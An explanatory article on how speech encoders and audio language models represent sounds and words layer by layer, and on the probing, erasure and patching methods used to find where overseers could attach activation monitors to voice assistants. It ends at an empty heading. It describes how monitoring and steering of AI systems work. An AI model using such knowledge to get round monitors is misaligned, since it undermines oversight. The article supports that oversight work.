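# Where meaning appears inside speech models, and where to attach monitors to voice AI

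## How does a voice assistant get from sound to an answer?

A voice assistant is a program that takes a spoken request and replies to it, usually in speech. The long-established way to build one joins three programs: a speech recogniser transcribes the words, a second program works out a reply from the text, and a synthesiser reads the reply aloud. The second program is now usually a language model, a neural network that generates text piece by piece. A system that transcribes speech and passes only the text to a language model is called a cascade. Over the past few years developers have also built audio language models, which take in the sound itself and can answer a question without transcribing it. Users get a reply sooner, but anyone checking what the system is doing loses the transcript, which is the easiest thing to check.

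Speech is harder for a language model to process than text. Text comes in ready-made units from a finite vocabulary, but *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (Mohamed, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out that speech is continuous, runs to thousands of measurements a second and has no obvious boundaries between units. Most of the components described below exist to deal with these difficulties.

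### One question, step by step

A user asks a voice assistant, "Which bank is closest?" The question lasts about 1.2 seconds. Qwen3-Omni, an openly released assistant from Alibaba, is a convenient example because *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes the whole path from waveform to reply.

The system first resamples the recording to 16,000 measurements a second, which gives a list of about 19,000 numbers. It then slides a 25-millisecond window along the list in steps of 10 milliseconds and measures the energy in 128 frequency bands at each step. The result is a mel-spectrogram, in this case a table with about 120 columns.

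This table goes into the speech encoder, a network that turns a sound signal into a sequence of vectors. Qwen3-Omni's encoder has roughly 0.6 billion parameters. It first shortens the sequence eightfold, so that each vector covers about 80 milliseconds and the whole question becomes about 15 vectors. The vectors then pass through a stack of Transformer layers, each of which updates the vector at every position using information from other positions. The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. In an early layer, a hidden state may reflect little beyond its own slice of sound, but in later layers it can depend on several seconds of context.

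A connector, usually a small network, then maps the encoder's outputs into the vector space the language model uses for text input. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025) call this part a modality adapter in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* and note that it can also shorten the sequence, since speech produces far more vectors than the same words in writing. The language model receives the question as a sequence of audio vectors alongside any written instructions, then generates a text reply.

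Some audio language models output only text. Qwen3-Omni adds speech to its main language model, the Thinker, with a second, smaller model called the Talker. The Talker produces codes for short stretches of speech, and a final network turns the codes into a waveform. The Qwen Team puts the theoretical delay before the first sound at 234 milliseconds, including 88 milliseconds for the Thinker to produce its first piece of text.

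Newer systems cut time into coarser slices. The successor model's encoder, described in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), outputs 6.25 vectors a second, so the same question becomes seven or eight vectors, each covering 160 milliseconds. A single vector will often cover several speech sounds. Even a 40-millisecond slice can mix sounds. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) found that one speech sound filled at least four fifths of the slice in 68.5% of non-silent slices of recorded English.

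### Four designs and what they leave to read

In a cascade, an overseer, meaning any person or program that checks the assistant, can read exactly what the language model reads. In one error case from *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026), a spoken quiz question mentioned a mountie, but the recogniser wrote "Amante". This removed the clue to Canada, and the cascade answered New York City instead of Toronto. Anyone with the transcript can find the mistake in seconds. Ultravox, an audio language model that Billa tested on the same question, gave the same wrong answer but left no transcript in which to find the mistake. However, a cascade loses any information in the speech that the transcript doesn't capture. Arora and colleagues add that its errors compound from stage to stage and that running the stages in series takes time, though they still consider it a strong baseline for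 many tasks.

The most common alternative attaches a speech encoder to a language model through a connector. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Qwen2-Audio, which is built from the encoder of the speech recogniser Whisper and the language model Qwen-7B. Qwen2-Audio represents every 40 milliseconds of sound as one vector, and its voice chat mode requires no typing. Fixie AI's *Ultravox* also has no separate recognition stage, and uses a projector to map the audio into the language model's space. Fixie AI's *Model Card for Ultravox* describes training that keeps the language model frozen and adjusts the audio side until the outputs match those the model would have given to text. This training does not reward replies that depend on tone of voice, and Fixie AI lists sensitivity to timing and emotion as future work.

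With this design, the overseer has a text version of the reply but not of the question. Qwen3-Omni separates the Thinker's text from the Talker so that a safety filter can intervene before the system speaks. However, the filter cannot check how the reply is spoken, because the Talker also takes audio and visual features directly from the Thinker. Waiting for a complete sentence before filtering also gives up much of the speed that the design was meant to provide.

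A different approach turns speech into something like text. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) describes models that do this. A speech encoder produces vectors, a clustering step replaces each vector with the number of its nearest cluster, and the language model trains on sequences that mix these numbered units with ordinary words. One training sequence might have "the monkey climbed" in letters, then unit numbers for the next stretch of speech, then "tree" in letters again. The model learns to continue across the switch. When both input and output are speech, the overseer may see only unit numbers, although Sternberg and colleagues found that the middle layers often hold the spoken word in a form that decodes as text. Other models in this family write text and speech units together, which gives the overseer at least a partial record.

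The newest design does away with the encoder. Gemma 4 12B, described in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026), cuts the raw waveform into 40-millisecond chunks of 640 numbers and projects each chunk straight into the language model. "Which bank is closest?" arrives as 30 chunks that no network has yet compared with one another. The smaller Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, keep a 305-million-parameter audio encoder. Google dropped the encoder from the 12B model to reduce delay and memory use, according to its article *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*. Mel-LLM, the system in *LLM can Read Spectrogram*, does much the same with patches of spectrogram and loses only a little accuracy in speech recognition.

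Encoder-free models still have to do the encoder's work somewhere. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, gave Gemma 4 12B the same recordings with different written instructions and pictures. The hidden states at the audio positions hardly changed through the first 12 of the model's 48 layers (similarity to a neutral condition stayed well above 0.9), and the surrounding text and images began to alter them only after that. The early layers behave much like a speech encoder that has no access to the rest of the input. The 12-layer boundary is not a general rule, since in Inkling-Small, an encoder-free model from Thinking Machines, the states at the audio positions stayed nearly constant across the different texts and images until the last layer. An overseer can read an encoder-free model's written reply, as with Qwen2-Audio, but cannot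 attach a monitor between the encoder and the language model, because the two are not separate.

### How speech encoders learn

The information a layer encodes depends partly on the model's training objective. Three of the encoders common in this field are self-supervised speech models, which learn from audio alone by predicting hidden parts of the signal.

The oldest of them is wav2vec 2.0, from Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*. A few convolutional layers turn the waveform into one vector every 20 milliseconds. Training hides about half of these vectors, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds, and a Transformer has to work out from the remainder what belongs in the gaps. It does not have to reproduce the sound. For each hidden moment it must pick the right unit, a quantised version of the original vector, out of 101 candidates, and the other 100 come from other hidden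 moments of the same recording. The loss at moment $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_m = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde{q} \in Q_t} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde{q})/\kappa)}$$

where $c_t$ is the Transformer's output, $q_t$ the correct unit, $Q_t$ the set of candidates, sim the cosine similarity and $\kappa$ a constant of 0.1. All the candidates share a speaker and a microphone, so knowing who is talking is little help in choosing among them. The correct answer is also a description of local sound, computed before any context comes in. The top of the network is therefore under pressure to return to something close to its input, which matters for anyone who expects the last layer to be the most abstract.

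*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) keeps the masking but changes the target. The researchers first sorted short frames of speech into 100 clusters by simple acoustic features and trained a network to predict the cluster numbers of masked frames. Then they sorted the hidden states from that network's sixth layer into 500 clusters and trained again on the new labels. The clusters don't have to be linguistically correct, and Hsu and colleagues stress that consistency matters more. Because the loss counts only masked frames, the network has to represent the unmasked sounds well and also learn which sounds tend to follow which. They describe this as learning an acoustic model and a language model at once.

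*WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) added interference to this scheme by mixing background noise or a second recording into the input, always over less than half of its length. It still trained the network to predict the cluster labels of the original speech. To do this, the network must keep track of which voice is the main one, so information about the speaker has a use that it lacks in HuBERT. WavLM also trained on 94,000 hours of audio, including podcasts, YouTube recordings and European Parliament sessions, whereas earlier models had relied mainly on audiobooks.

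*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, an encoder and decoder trained together on 680,000 hours of audio with matching text from the internet. The encoder processes 30 seconds of sound, and the decoder writes out the words. For 125,000 of those hours, the target was an English translation of foreign speech, which requires more than the sound of the words. Training rewards the encoder for capturing tone of voice only when tone changes the text, which it sometimes does because the transcripts kept their question marks and exclamation marks.

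Voice assistants tend to use speech encoders trained on transcripts. Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox use Whisper's encoder, and 90% of the training data for Qwen3-Omni's encoder was speech recognition data. But the layer-by-layer studies that Rahul and colleagues review mostly cover wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. A pattern found in those models is a reasonable first guess about an assistant, but it shouldn't be treated as a measurement of the assistant itself.

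### The levels of information in speech

"Meaning" is too vague a word for deciding what a layer contains. It helps to separate several levels, each with a pair of utterances that differ at that level.

| Level | What it covers | A pair that differs at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustics | Pitch, loudness and the spread of energy over frequencies | The same word from two people |
| Phones and phonemes | A phone is a single speech sound as pronounced; a phoneme is the abstract category that distinguishes words | The "p" in "pin" has a puff of air and the "p" in "spin" has none: two phones, one phoneme |
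| Word form | The sequence of phonemes, or of letters, that makes up a word | "Sofa" and "couch": different forms, nearly the same meaning |
| Word meaning | What the word refers to in its context | A "bank" with cash machines and a "bank" beside a river |
| Sentence meaning | What the words amount to in combination | "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" |
| Paralinguistic information | What a voice conveys beyond its words: emotion, emphasis, age, accent, speaker identity | "Great job", once sincere and once sarcastic |

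The words "bear" and "bare" show how the levels differ. In most accents they have the same phonemes, so a layer that encodes only speech sounds cannot distinguish them. Choosing the right spelling for a transcript requires the neighbouring words, so if a classifier can read the correct spelling from a hidden state, the network has used context. This doesn't show that the network represents an animal, because "bear" and "bare" differ in both spelling and meaning. Separating the two requires pairs like "sofa" and "couch", which are spelled differently but mean nearly the same thing.

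A sincere "Great job" and a sarcastic one have the same phonemes, words and literal meaning, and both give the same transcript. They differ in pitch, timing and loudness, and these differences reverse what the speaker means. Paralinguistic information therefore starts in the acoustics and affects how a listener should interpret everything else, rather than being another level above sentence meaning.

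Billa offers a way to say when this matters. Let $A$ be the audio, $T$ its transcript and $Y$ the thing one wants to know, such as the topic of a question or whether a remark is sarcastic. The acoustic surplus is

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the topic of "Which bank is closest?" the surplus is close to zero, and for sarcasm it can be large. It also grows when the recogniser makes mistakes that matter, as "Amante" did. The surplus measures what the sound has to offer over the transcript. Whether a given model takes advantage of it is a separate matter.

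### What a monitor and an intervention need

A monitor is a detector that checks a system as it runs and flags possible problems. It can work from a transcript or from the reply. An activation monitor reads hidden states instead, so it can operate where no text exists. An intervention changes what the system does. It may block or rewrite a reply before the synthesiser converts it to speech, or act inside the network, for instance by steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states at run time.

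A monitor needs a place where the information is present and readable, while an intervention needs one where the model still depends on it. These places can differ because a layer can hold a property that no later layer uses. Rahul and colleagues map what a simple classifier can recover at each layer of Gemma 4 12B, but they leave open whether the model uses it.

An overseer could run a separate recogniser alongside the assistant and read its transcript. This takes little compute and is often sensible. But the assistant may have interpreted the sound differently from the recogniser, and transcripts also leave out tone of voice.

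When a user asks "Which bank is closest?", a monitor might have to detect that the user said "bank", that they want a place to get cash rather than a riverbank, and whether the model is about to open a map or send the user's location to another service. These facts may become readable at different layers or at different positions in the sequence, and the model may not represent its next action anywhere until the question ends. If the system produces no transcript, where and when can a monitor detect each fact?

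## How can researchers tell what a layer contains?

A hidden state in Gemma 4 12B is a list of 3,840 unlabeled numbers. To find out whether it contains any information about the word "bank", researchers can read the numbers without changing them, or change them and see how the reply is affected. According to *PatchLens* (2026), reading shows what a model represents, while altering shows what it uses.

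### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the hidden states of one layer. They run recordings through the network, store that layer's states and leave the network itself frozen. Each stored state $h$ gets a label from human annotation, such as the phone at that moment. The probe then computes

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. The probe is deliberately weak. A deep network in its place could work out the phones from almost any faithful copy of the sound, so its success would say little about the layer.

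Even a linear probe can memorise its training data. The phone probe that Rahul and colleagues trained on Gemma 4 12B has about 219,000 weights and learned from at most 80,000 labelled slices of sound. They therefore tested it on speakers who were not in its training data. Otherwise it could have scored well just by learning how particular people pronounce "s". They also used the same sample and speaker groups for every layer, so an easier set of test speakers couldn't make one layer look better than another.

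A control measures how well a probe scores when its labels don't depend on the property being studied. In the simplest control, researchers shuffle the labels at random and retrain the probe. This can expose errors in the procedure and quirks of the scoring, but the control score is easy to beat because shuffled labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new speakers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a stricter control for text models. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

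Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random control tags. In labelling words by part of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random tags, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network was much better at memorising random tags, so its score on the real labels is weaker evidence about what the layer contains.

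A probe can also score well by using position in the sequence instead of the information it is meant to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this by shuffling labels only among states at the same position. The same problem arises with voice recordings, since greetings and wake words nearly always come at the start.

### A phone classifier in numbers

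Rahul and colleagues' probe sorts 40-millisecond slices of recorded English into 57 phones. Its score, macro-F1, combines precision and recall for each phone. For "s", precision $P$ is the share of slices labelled "s" that are "s", and recall $R$ is the share of real "s" slices that the probe labels "s". The F1 score for each phone is $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average over all 57 phones, so rare phones count as much as common ones.

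| Classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Always answers with the commonest phone | 0.003 |
| Linear probe trained on shuffled labels | about 0.016 |
| Linear probe on the vectors entering the first layer | 0.04 |
| Linear probe on layer 11, the peak | 0.646 |

The majority baseline has a low macro-F1 because it always predicts the most common phone, so the other 56 phones score zero. For that phone, recall is 1 and precision equals its share of the slices. The unrounded macro-F1 of 0.0026 implies that the phone fills about 8% of slices, so the baseline's accuracy would also be about 8%. The shuffled control has a slightly higher macro-F1, close to 1/57 (0.018), because it spreads its predictions over many phones.

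The gap between 0.016 and 0.646 shows that a linear classifier can separate phones at layer 11, even for unfamiliar voices. Chance and the frequency of common phones can't explain the gap. But it doesn't prove that Gemma has discrete phone categories, since fine acoustic detail could support the same classifier. The input vectors contain the phone information despite their score of 0.04, because they are a direct projection of the waveform, and a person could identify the phones by listening to it. A linear probe can't separate the phones in that form. None of the four numbers indicates whether Gemma needs phones to answer a question.

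### Canonical correlation and mutual information

Canonical correlation compares two sets of vectors that describe the same stretches of speech. Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, took a layer's hidden states as one set, $X$. For the other set, $Y$, they used mel-spectrogram features, phone labels or word labels, writing each label as a row of zeros with a single one. The method looks for a direction in each set such that the two projections correlate as strongly as possible:

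$$\rho_1 = \max_{v,w}\ \mathrm{corr}(v^{\top}X,\ w^{\top}Y)$$

It then finds further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Pasad and colleagues averaged the correlations, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the data. The maximum result is 1.

With hundreds of dimensions, some direction will correlate with almost anything by chance. Pasad and colleagues therefore fitted the directions on 80% of the data, tuned them on another 10% and reported the score on the remaining 10%. They also measured untrained networks of the same shape to check that the architecture alone didn't produce the pattern. The method needs little data or computing, and its word scores ranked layers much as performance on real speech tasks did (mean rank correlation 0.90). Its main weakness comes from the labels. Each word is labeled with a row of zeros containing a single one,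 which makes "sofa" as different from "couch" as from "bank". A high word score therefore shows that a layer identifies words, but not whether it groups them by meaning. Encoding models, which predict brain recordings from hidden states, use a similar linear fit.

Mutual information, the measure behind the acoustic surplus, can also show how many bits a hidden state holds about a label. It picks up any relationship, however tangled, and for that reason it is a poor guide to where a property emerges. Processing can't add information about the input, so the waveform of an utterance already contains everything that any layer will hold about its phones. What changes from layer to layer is how easily a simple classifier can get at it. *LEACE* (2023) uses a measure that captures this, counting only what a chosen family of classifiers $\mathcal{V}$ can extract:

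$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to z) = \mathrm{entropy}(z) - \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathrm{loss}(f)$$

Suppose 57 phones were equally common. Their entropy, the uncertainty before anyone looks at the layer, would be 5.8 bits. If a probe's expected loss were 2 bits, the layer would hold at least 3.8 bits of information about the phone. A stronger family of classifiers might extract more from the same layer, so this estimate depends on the probe as well as the layer.

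### Reading a layer as words

A language model ends with an output step that converts the last hidden state into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step early. At position $i$ and layer $\ell$ it computes

$$p_i^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^{(\ell)})\right)$$

where Norm rescales the state as the model does before its real output, and $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ has one row for each vocabulary entry. The method needs no training. If "bank" comes out on top at an audio position halfway up the model, the hidden state there already points towards the written word.

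In early layers, the logit lens usually outputs noise. Training fits $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ to the final layer, and nothing forces early layers to use the same directions. The mismatch is worse at audio positions, where the vectors from the connector may not resemble any written word. It is also hard to see in the output, because softmax probabilities always add up to one, so some word ranks first even when the state has nothing to do with words. At layer 8 of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, Billa found that no more than 0.5% of the decoded pieces of text appeared in the transcript. Yet a trained probe recovered about half the characters from Qwen2-Audio's states at layer 0, so noise from the logit lens is not evidence that text is absent.

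The latent lens identifies words without using the model's output step. Sternberg and colleagues ran written text through a speech language model and averaged the hidden states for each word at each layer. They then ranked the words by how closely these averages matched a state from spoken input. The lens can only return words from the prepared list, and its single average for "bank" combines the financial and river meanings. On one set of natural recordings, Sternberg and colleagues counted how often the spoken word appeared among the top ten candidates at any layer. For the same model, the rate was 72% with the logit lens, 40% with the latent lens and 89% with a linear probe, so any estimate of how much text a model holds should name the tool used.

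Speech encoders have no vocabulary, so Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, skipped the upper encoder layers and passed an intermediate layer's output straight to the text-producing half of the system. With Qwen2-Audio, this produced the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" for 390 of 400 recordings, whether the speaker used English, Spanish or Chinese. They suspect that the model memorised it from a training set of emotional speech. The sentence came from Qwen2-Audio's language model, which produces fluent text even when its input is unusable.

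### Concept erasure

To find out whether a model needs a property, researchers can remove it from the hidden states, let the model carry on and measure its answers. *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, provides a method that Billa later applied to voice models. It rests on a theorem: no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a property if, and only if, every class has the same average hidden state. To hide voicing, for instance, it is enough to move the states until the average voiced sound and the average unvoiced sound coincide. LEACE does this with the smallest possible average change:

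$$r(h) = h - M^{+} P M (h - \mu)$$

The formula subtracts the overall average $\mu$ and multiplies by $M$, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. $P$ then keeps only the part in directions correlated with the property. $M^{+}$ reverses the rescaling, and the last step subtracts the result from the original state.

Almost any damage makes a network worse, so an erasure test needs a control that removes the same number of random directions. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) reports an unusually clear result using an older erasure method. Removing the value of the sum from a middle layer of a small model cut its addition accuracy from 100% to 0.13%, while removing random directions left it at 100%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes a further check, restoring the erased information to see whether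 performance recovers.

The method used to erase a property can change which layer appears to depend on it most. *LEACE* repeats an earlier experiment on BERT, a text model, that removed information about parts of speech from one layer at a time. The older method removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11. Probes read parts of speech best at layers before layer 11, so the model did not depend on this information most where it was easiest to read.

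LEACE doesn't guarantee that a nonlinear model can't recover the erased property. Two classes can have the same average but different spreads, and the network's nonlinear later layers could use that difference. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a property can survive within subgroups. For example, erasing accent across all recordings might still leave it detectable among questions alone. The model may also rebuild the property from layers where it wasn't erased, which is why Billa erased at nine layers at once. Properties can also overlap. In Qwen2-Audio, erasing pitch and loudness made the text harder to decode too.

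### Activation patching

Activation patching copies part of one run of a model into another. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as a comparison of separate passes. To apply it to a voice assistant, a researcher could play "Which bank is closest?" and save the hidden states, then play "Which park is closest?" and note the reply. In a third pass the researcher plays the park question again, but overwrites the states for "park" at one layer with the saved states for "bank". If the assistant now looks for banks, those states carried the difference. Glazer and colleagues write the replacement as

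$$\tilde{a} = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\mathrm{orig}} + \alpha\,a_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

where $\alpha = 1$ swaps the original activation completely for the reference.

Researchers have used activation patching to study how Whisper transcribes sentences in which a speaker says something unexpected, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 of 700 cases. Patching in activations from a recording of white noise made it write the spoken word in 136 of those 153, and patching only the encoder was enough in 130. Context therefore influences the encoder's output as well as the decoder's choice of words. But white noise disrupts everything a component carries, so the experiment doesn't show whether the encoder represents meaning or has learned which sounds usually follow each other.

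Patching is harder with speech because "bank" and "park" have to occupy the same slices in both recordings, or the patch will overwrite the wrong sounds. A patched state may also be a mixture that the model never produces by itself. If so, a strange reply reflects the mixture more than the model's normal operation.

### How a good score can mislead

A property can be easy to decode from a layer without affecting the model's behaviour. Whisper sometimes writes confident sentences for recordings that contain no speech. Glazer and colleagues mixed such recordings with real speech and trained probes on the decoder's hidden states. From layer 10 to layer 28, the probes separated speech from non-speech with 100% accuracy, although Whisper had transcribed both. The two kinds of recording came from different collections, which may have made them easier to separate. Probes can also decode information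 that a text model fails to use. When a language model picked the wrong value in a test from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on its final layer still recovered the right one 74% of the time.

Networks retain much information that their task doesn't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes small models trained on data in which one property was pure noise with respect to the task. Probes could still read that property well above chance. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) concludes from erasure experiments that a high probing score doesn't mean later layers use the information.

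Another mistake is to assume that a probe trained on semantic labels must be detecting meaning. Glazer and colleagues synthesised 50 words in each of eleven categories, such as fruits, countries and professions, and trained probes on Whisper's encoder to tell pairs of categories apart. Average accuracy reached 85.6% in the last layer, which they interpret as semantic understanding. But words in a category often sound alike. Many countries end in "-ia" or "-land" and many professions in "-er" or "-ist", so a probe could learn the endings. Consistent with this, countries were the easiest category, at 91.2%. But accuracy was only 73.0% for academic subjects, which share endings like "-ology", so endings can't be the whole explanation. Glazer and colleagues report no baseline that predicts the category from phonemes alone, and without one we can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from sound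 and how much from meaning.

In *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024) ran a baseline of this kind on a popular test of classifying what spoken commands are for. They replaced each command with a count of how often each word appeared in it, which discards word order and contains no information about what the words mean. A simple decision tree scored 100% using these counts. Speech encoders had scored over 99% on the same test, which had looked like evidence of understanding.

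Averaging over time causes the opposite error by making a brief signal seem absent. Many studies average all the hidden states in a word or an utterance before training a probe. In Sternberg and colleagues' recordings, a typical word covered six positions. In 82% of the cases where the logit lens found the word at a given layer, it found it at only one or two of those positions. The score was 61.7% when a match at any position counted, 33.9% when only the last position counted, and 9.2% when only the first did. "Which bank is closest?" takes up about 15 positions in Qwen3-Omni. If "bank" is readable at only one of them, averaging over the question shrinks the signal to about a fifteenth.

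Taking the best position instead makes a chance hit more likely, so the control must also take the best position. For each spoken word, Sternberg and colleagues applied their rule to 20 other words of similar frequency. The pooling method can also bias a result towards sound or meaning. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the middle slice of a word preserved the word's identity better than the average did, while the average preserved more of the similarity between synonyms.

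### Peak layers and relative depth

Rahul and colleagues tested 49 sets of hidden states for each property. The highest of 49 noisy scores is partly luck, so they report a range as well as a peak. The phone probe peaks at layer 11 and is within 5% of that score only at layers 8 to 11. Under a stricter rule, which accepts any layer within one standard error of the peak, layer 10 does as well as layer 11. Voicing peaks at layer 7 and is within 5% of its peak score at layers 2 to 13, so it would be far too precise to say that phones appear four layers after voicing.

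Which layer scores highest can also depend on the measure. Hewitt and Liang compared two layers of ELMo, an early text model. The first layer had higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer made individual words easier to recognise, which helped the probe memorise them.

To compare networks of different sizes, researchers often divide the layer number by the total, so layer 11 of 48 has a relative depth of 0.23. Relative depth helps researchers choose where to look first in an unfamiliar model, but layers at the same relative depth in two models aren't necessarily at the same stage of processing. Pasad and colleagues found that phone and word information peaks in intermediate layers of wav2vec 2.0 and closer to the top in HuBERT, even when the two networks have the same number of layers. They attribute the difference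 to what each network learned to predict. Relative depth also leaves out any processing that happens before the first counted layer. A quarter of the way up Gemma 4 12B, the sound has been through about a dozen layers, while at the same relative depth in Qwen2-Audio's language model, it has also been through a 32-layer speech encoder.

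## Which layers of a speech encoder carry sounds and words?

In self-supervised speech models, acoustic detail is easiest to read from the first few layers, and phones and words from the middle or upper layers. Which layer is best for phones and words, and whether they remain readable at the top, depends mostly on what the model was trained to predict. Whisper's encoder was trained with transcripts and has a different profile, which matters because Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox both use that encoder.

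### The original map of wav2vec 2.0

The standard picture comes from Pasad, Chou and Livescu's *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021). They ran recorded audiobooks through wav2vec 2.0 and split each layer's hidden states at phone and word boundaries. They averaged the vectors across the whole of each word, but only across the middle third of each phone, because a phone's edges blend into neighbouring sounds. They then clustered these averages, using 500 clusters for phones and 5,000 for words, and measured the mutual information between the clusters and the true labels.

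In the 12-layer version, phone information was highest around layers 6 and 7, and word identity followed a similar curve. The two curves differed in a 24-layer version trained on 60,000 hours of speech. Phone information peaked at layer 11, dipped, and peaked again at layers 18 and 19, while word identity was about equally strong from layer 12 to layer 18. Pasad and colleagues infer that these middle layers draw on the most context and keep less phonetic detail. A 24-layer network trained on only 960 hours showed no dip, so they attribute the dip to the larger training set and not to the extra layers.

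A curve can fall even if the network has kept the information, because these measurements cover only the vectors within a phone's or word's own stretch of time, and a Transformer can move information to other positions. If the vectors for "bank" lose the word's identity in an upper layer, the vectors for "closest" might still carry it.

### Why the last layers return towards the input

Pasad and colleagues also compared the output of each Transformer layer with the vectors entering the first layer. The similarity fell towards the middle of the network and then rose again, as it would in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. The training objective explains this pattern well. Information about the missing word helps the middle layers predict what belongs in a gap, but the top layer still has to express that prediction in terms of local sound.

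If the training objective causes the upper layers to return toward the input, a different objective should remove that return. Pasad and colleagues found this in published versions of wav2vec 2.0 that had been further trained to transcribe speech as letters. The upper layers of these models kept moving away from the input. Word information improved in layers 19 to 24, but phone information did not always improve.

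They also reset the last three layers of the 12-layer model to random weights before training it on ten minutes of transcribed speech. The word error rate on clean recordings fell from 49.0% to 44.1%, so random weights were a better starting point for transcription than what those layers had learned. With ten hours of transcribed speech, resetting one layer lowered the error rate only from 11.3% to 10.9%.

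At least one of the last two layers usually breaks the trend of the layers below. The break disappeared when Pasad and colleagues masked parts of the recording, as in training, and measured only the masked parts. An encoder in use normally receives unmasked speech, so its final layers operate under conditions that the training loss never covered. This is another reason not to read from the top of wav2vec 2.0 by default.

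### The prediction target sets the peak

Pasad and colleagues compared 11 models in 2022 and found that information about phones and words peaks in higher layers in HuBERT than in wav2vec 2.0. XLSR-53, a multilingual model that, like wav2vec 2.0, has to recover local sound features, showed a pattern similar to wav2vec 2.0's. WavLM and the lip-reading model AV-HuBERT, which predict cluster labels derived from an intermediate layer, were closer to HuBERT. In the untrained control network, the states hardly changed from layer to layer, so the pattern comes from training.

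However, the two groups also differ in their training loss. Wav2vec 2.0 chooses among candidates (a contrastive loss), while HuBERT predicts a label. Huo and Dunbar (2025) separated the effects of target and loss by training HuBERT with each loss in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*. They trained both versions in HuBERT's usual two rounds, first on acoustic clusters and then on clusters of sixth-layer states.

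The choice of loss had no comparable effect. After the first round, correlation with word identity peaked at about 0.6 in layers 6 and 7, then fell nearly to its starting level by the top layer. After the second round, it peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell far less. Longer training can't explain this change, because a wav2vec 2.0 model given as many updates as both rounds combined still resembled the first-round models. Huo and Dunbar tested only 12-layer networks, but for networks of that depth, theirs is the cleanest evidence that the training target determines which layers words can be read from.

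In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) found the same shift for phonemes. They trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 from scratch and fitted classifiers to every layer at successive points in training. HuBERT's best layer for telling 38 phonemes apart was layer 5 at the end of the first training round and layer 9 after the same number of updates in the second. A linear probe gave the same two layers. In wav2vec 2.0, the best layers were 7 and 8 from early in training onward.

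Using a layer other than 9 to identify phonemes makes fairly little difference in the finished HuBERT. Macro-F1 was about 0.75 in layers 7 to 10, 0.72 in the last two and 0.68 in the first three. The choice of layer matters more in wav2vec 2.0, which scored 0.83 at layer 8 and 0.69 at layer 12.

Simpler properties behaved differently. In both networks, absolute pitch was most readable at layer 1 throughout training. Whether the pitch was high or low for that speaker was almost equally readable at every layer, though slightly more so in the middle. Boundaries between phones were also about equally easy to find at every layer. Tanibata and colleagues explain that a boundary is usually a sudden local change in the sound, so detecting it requires little context.

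These maps also help in choosing a layer. When Pasad and colleagues trained small task models on single frozen layers in 2022, the best layer was never one of the final two. For speech recognition, the best single layer beat a learned mixture of all layers in three of the models, by a relative 4 to 9%. But a fairly high correlation on a map does not guarantee that a layer is usable. Recognisers that used layer 22 or 24 of the larger wav2vec 2.0 failed to train, even though the correlation with phone labels there was about 0.6.

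### Phones or phonemes?

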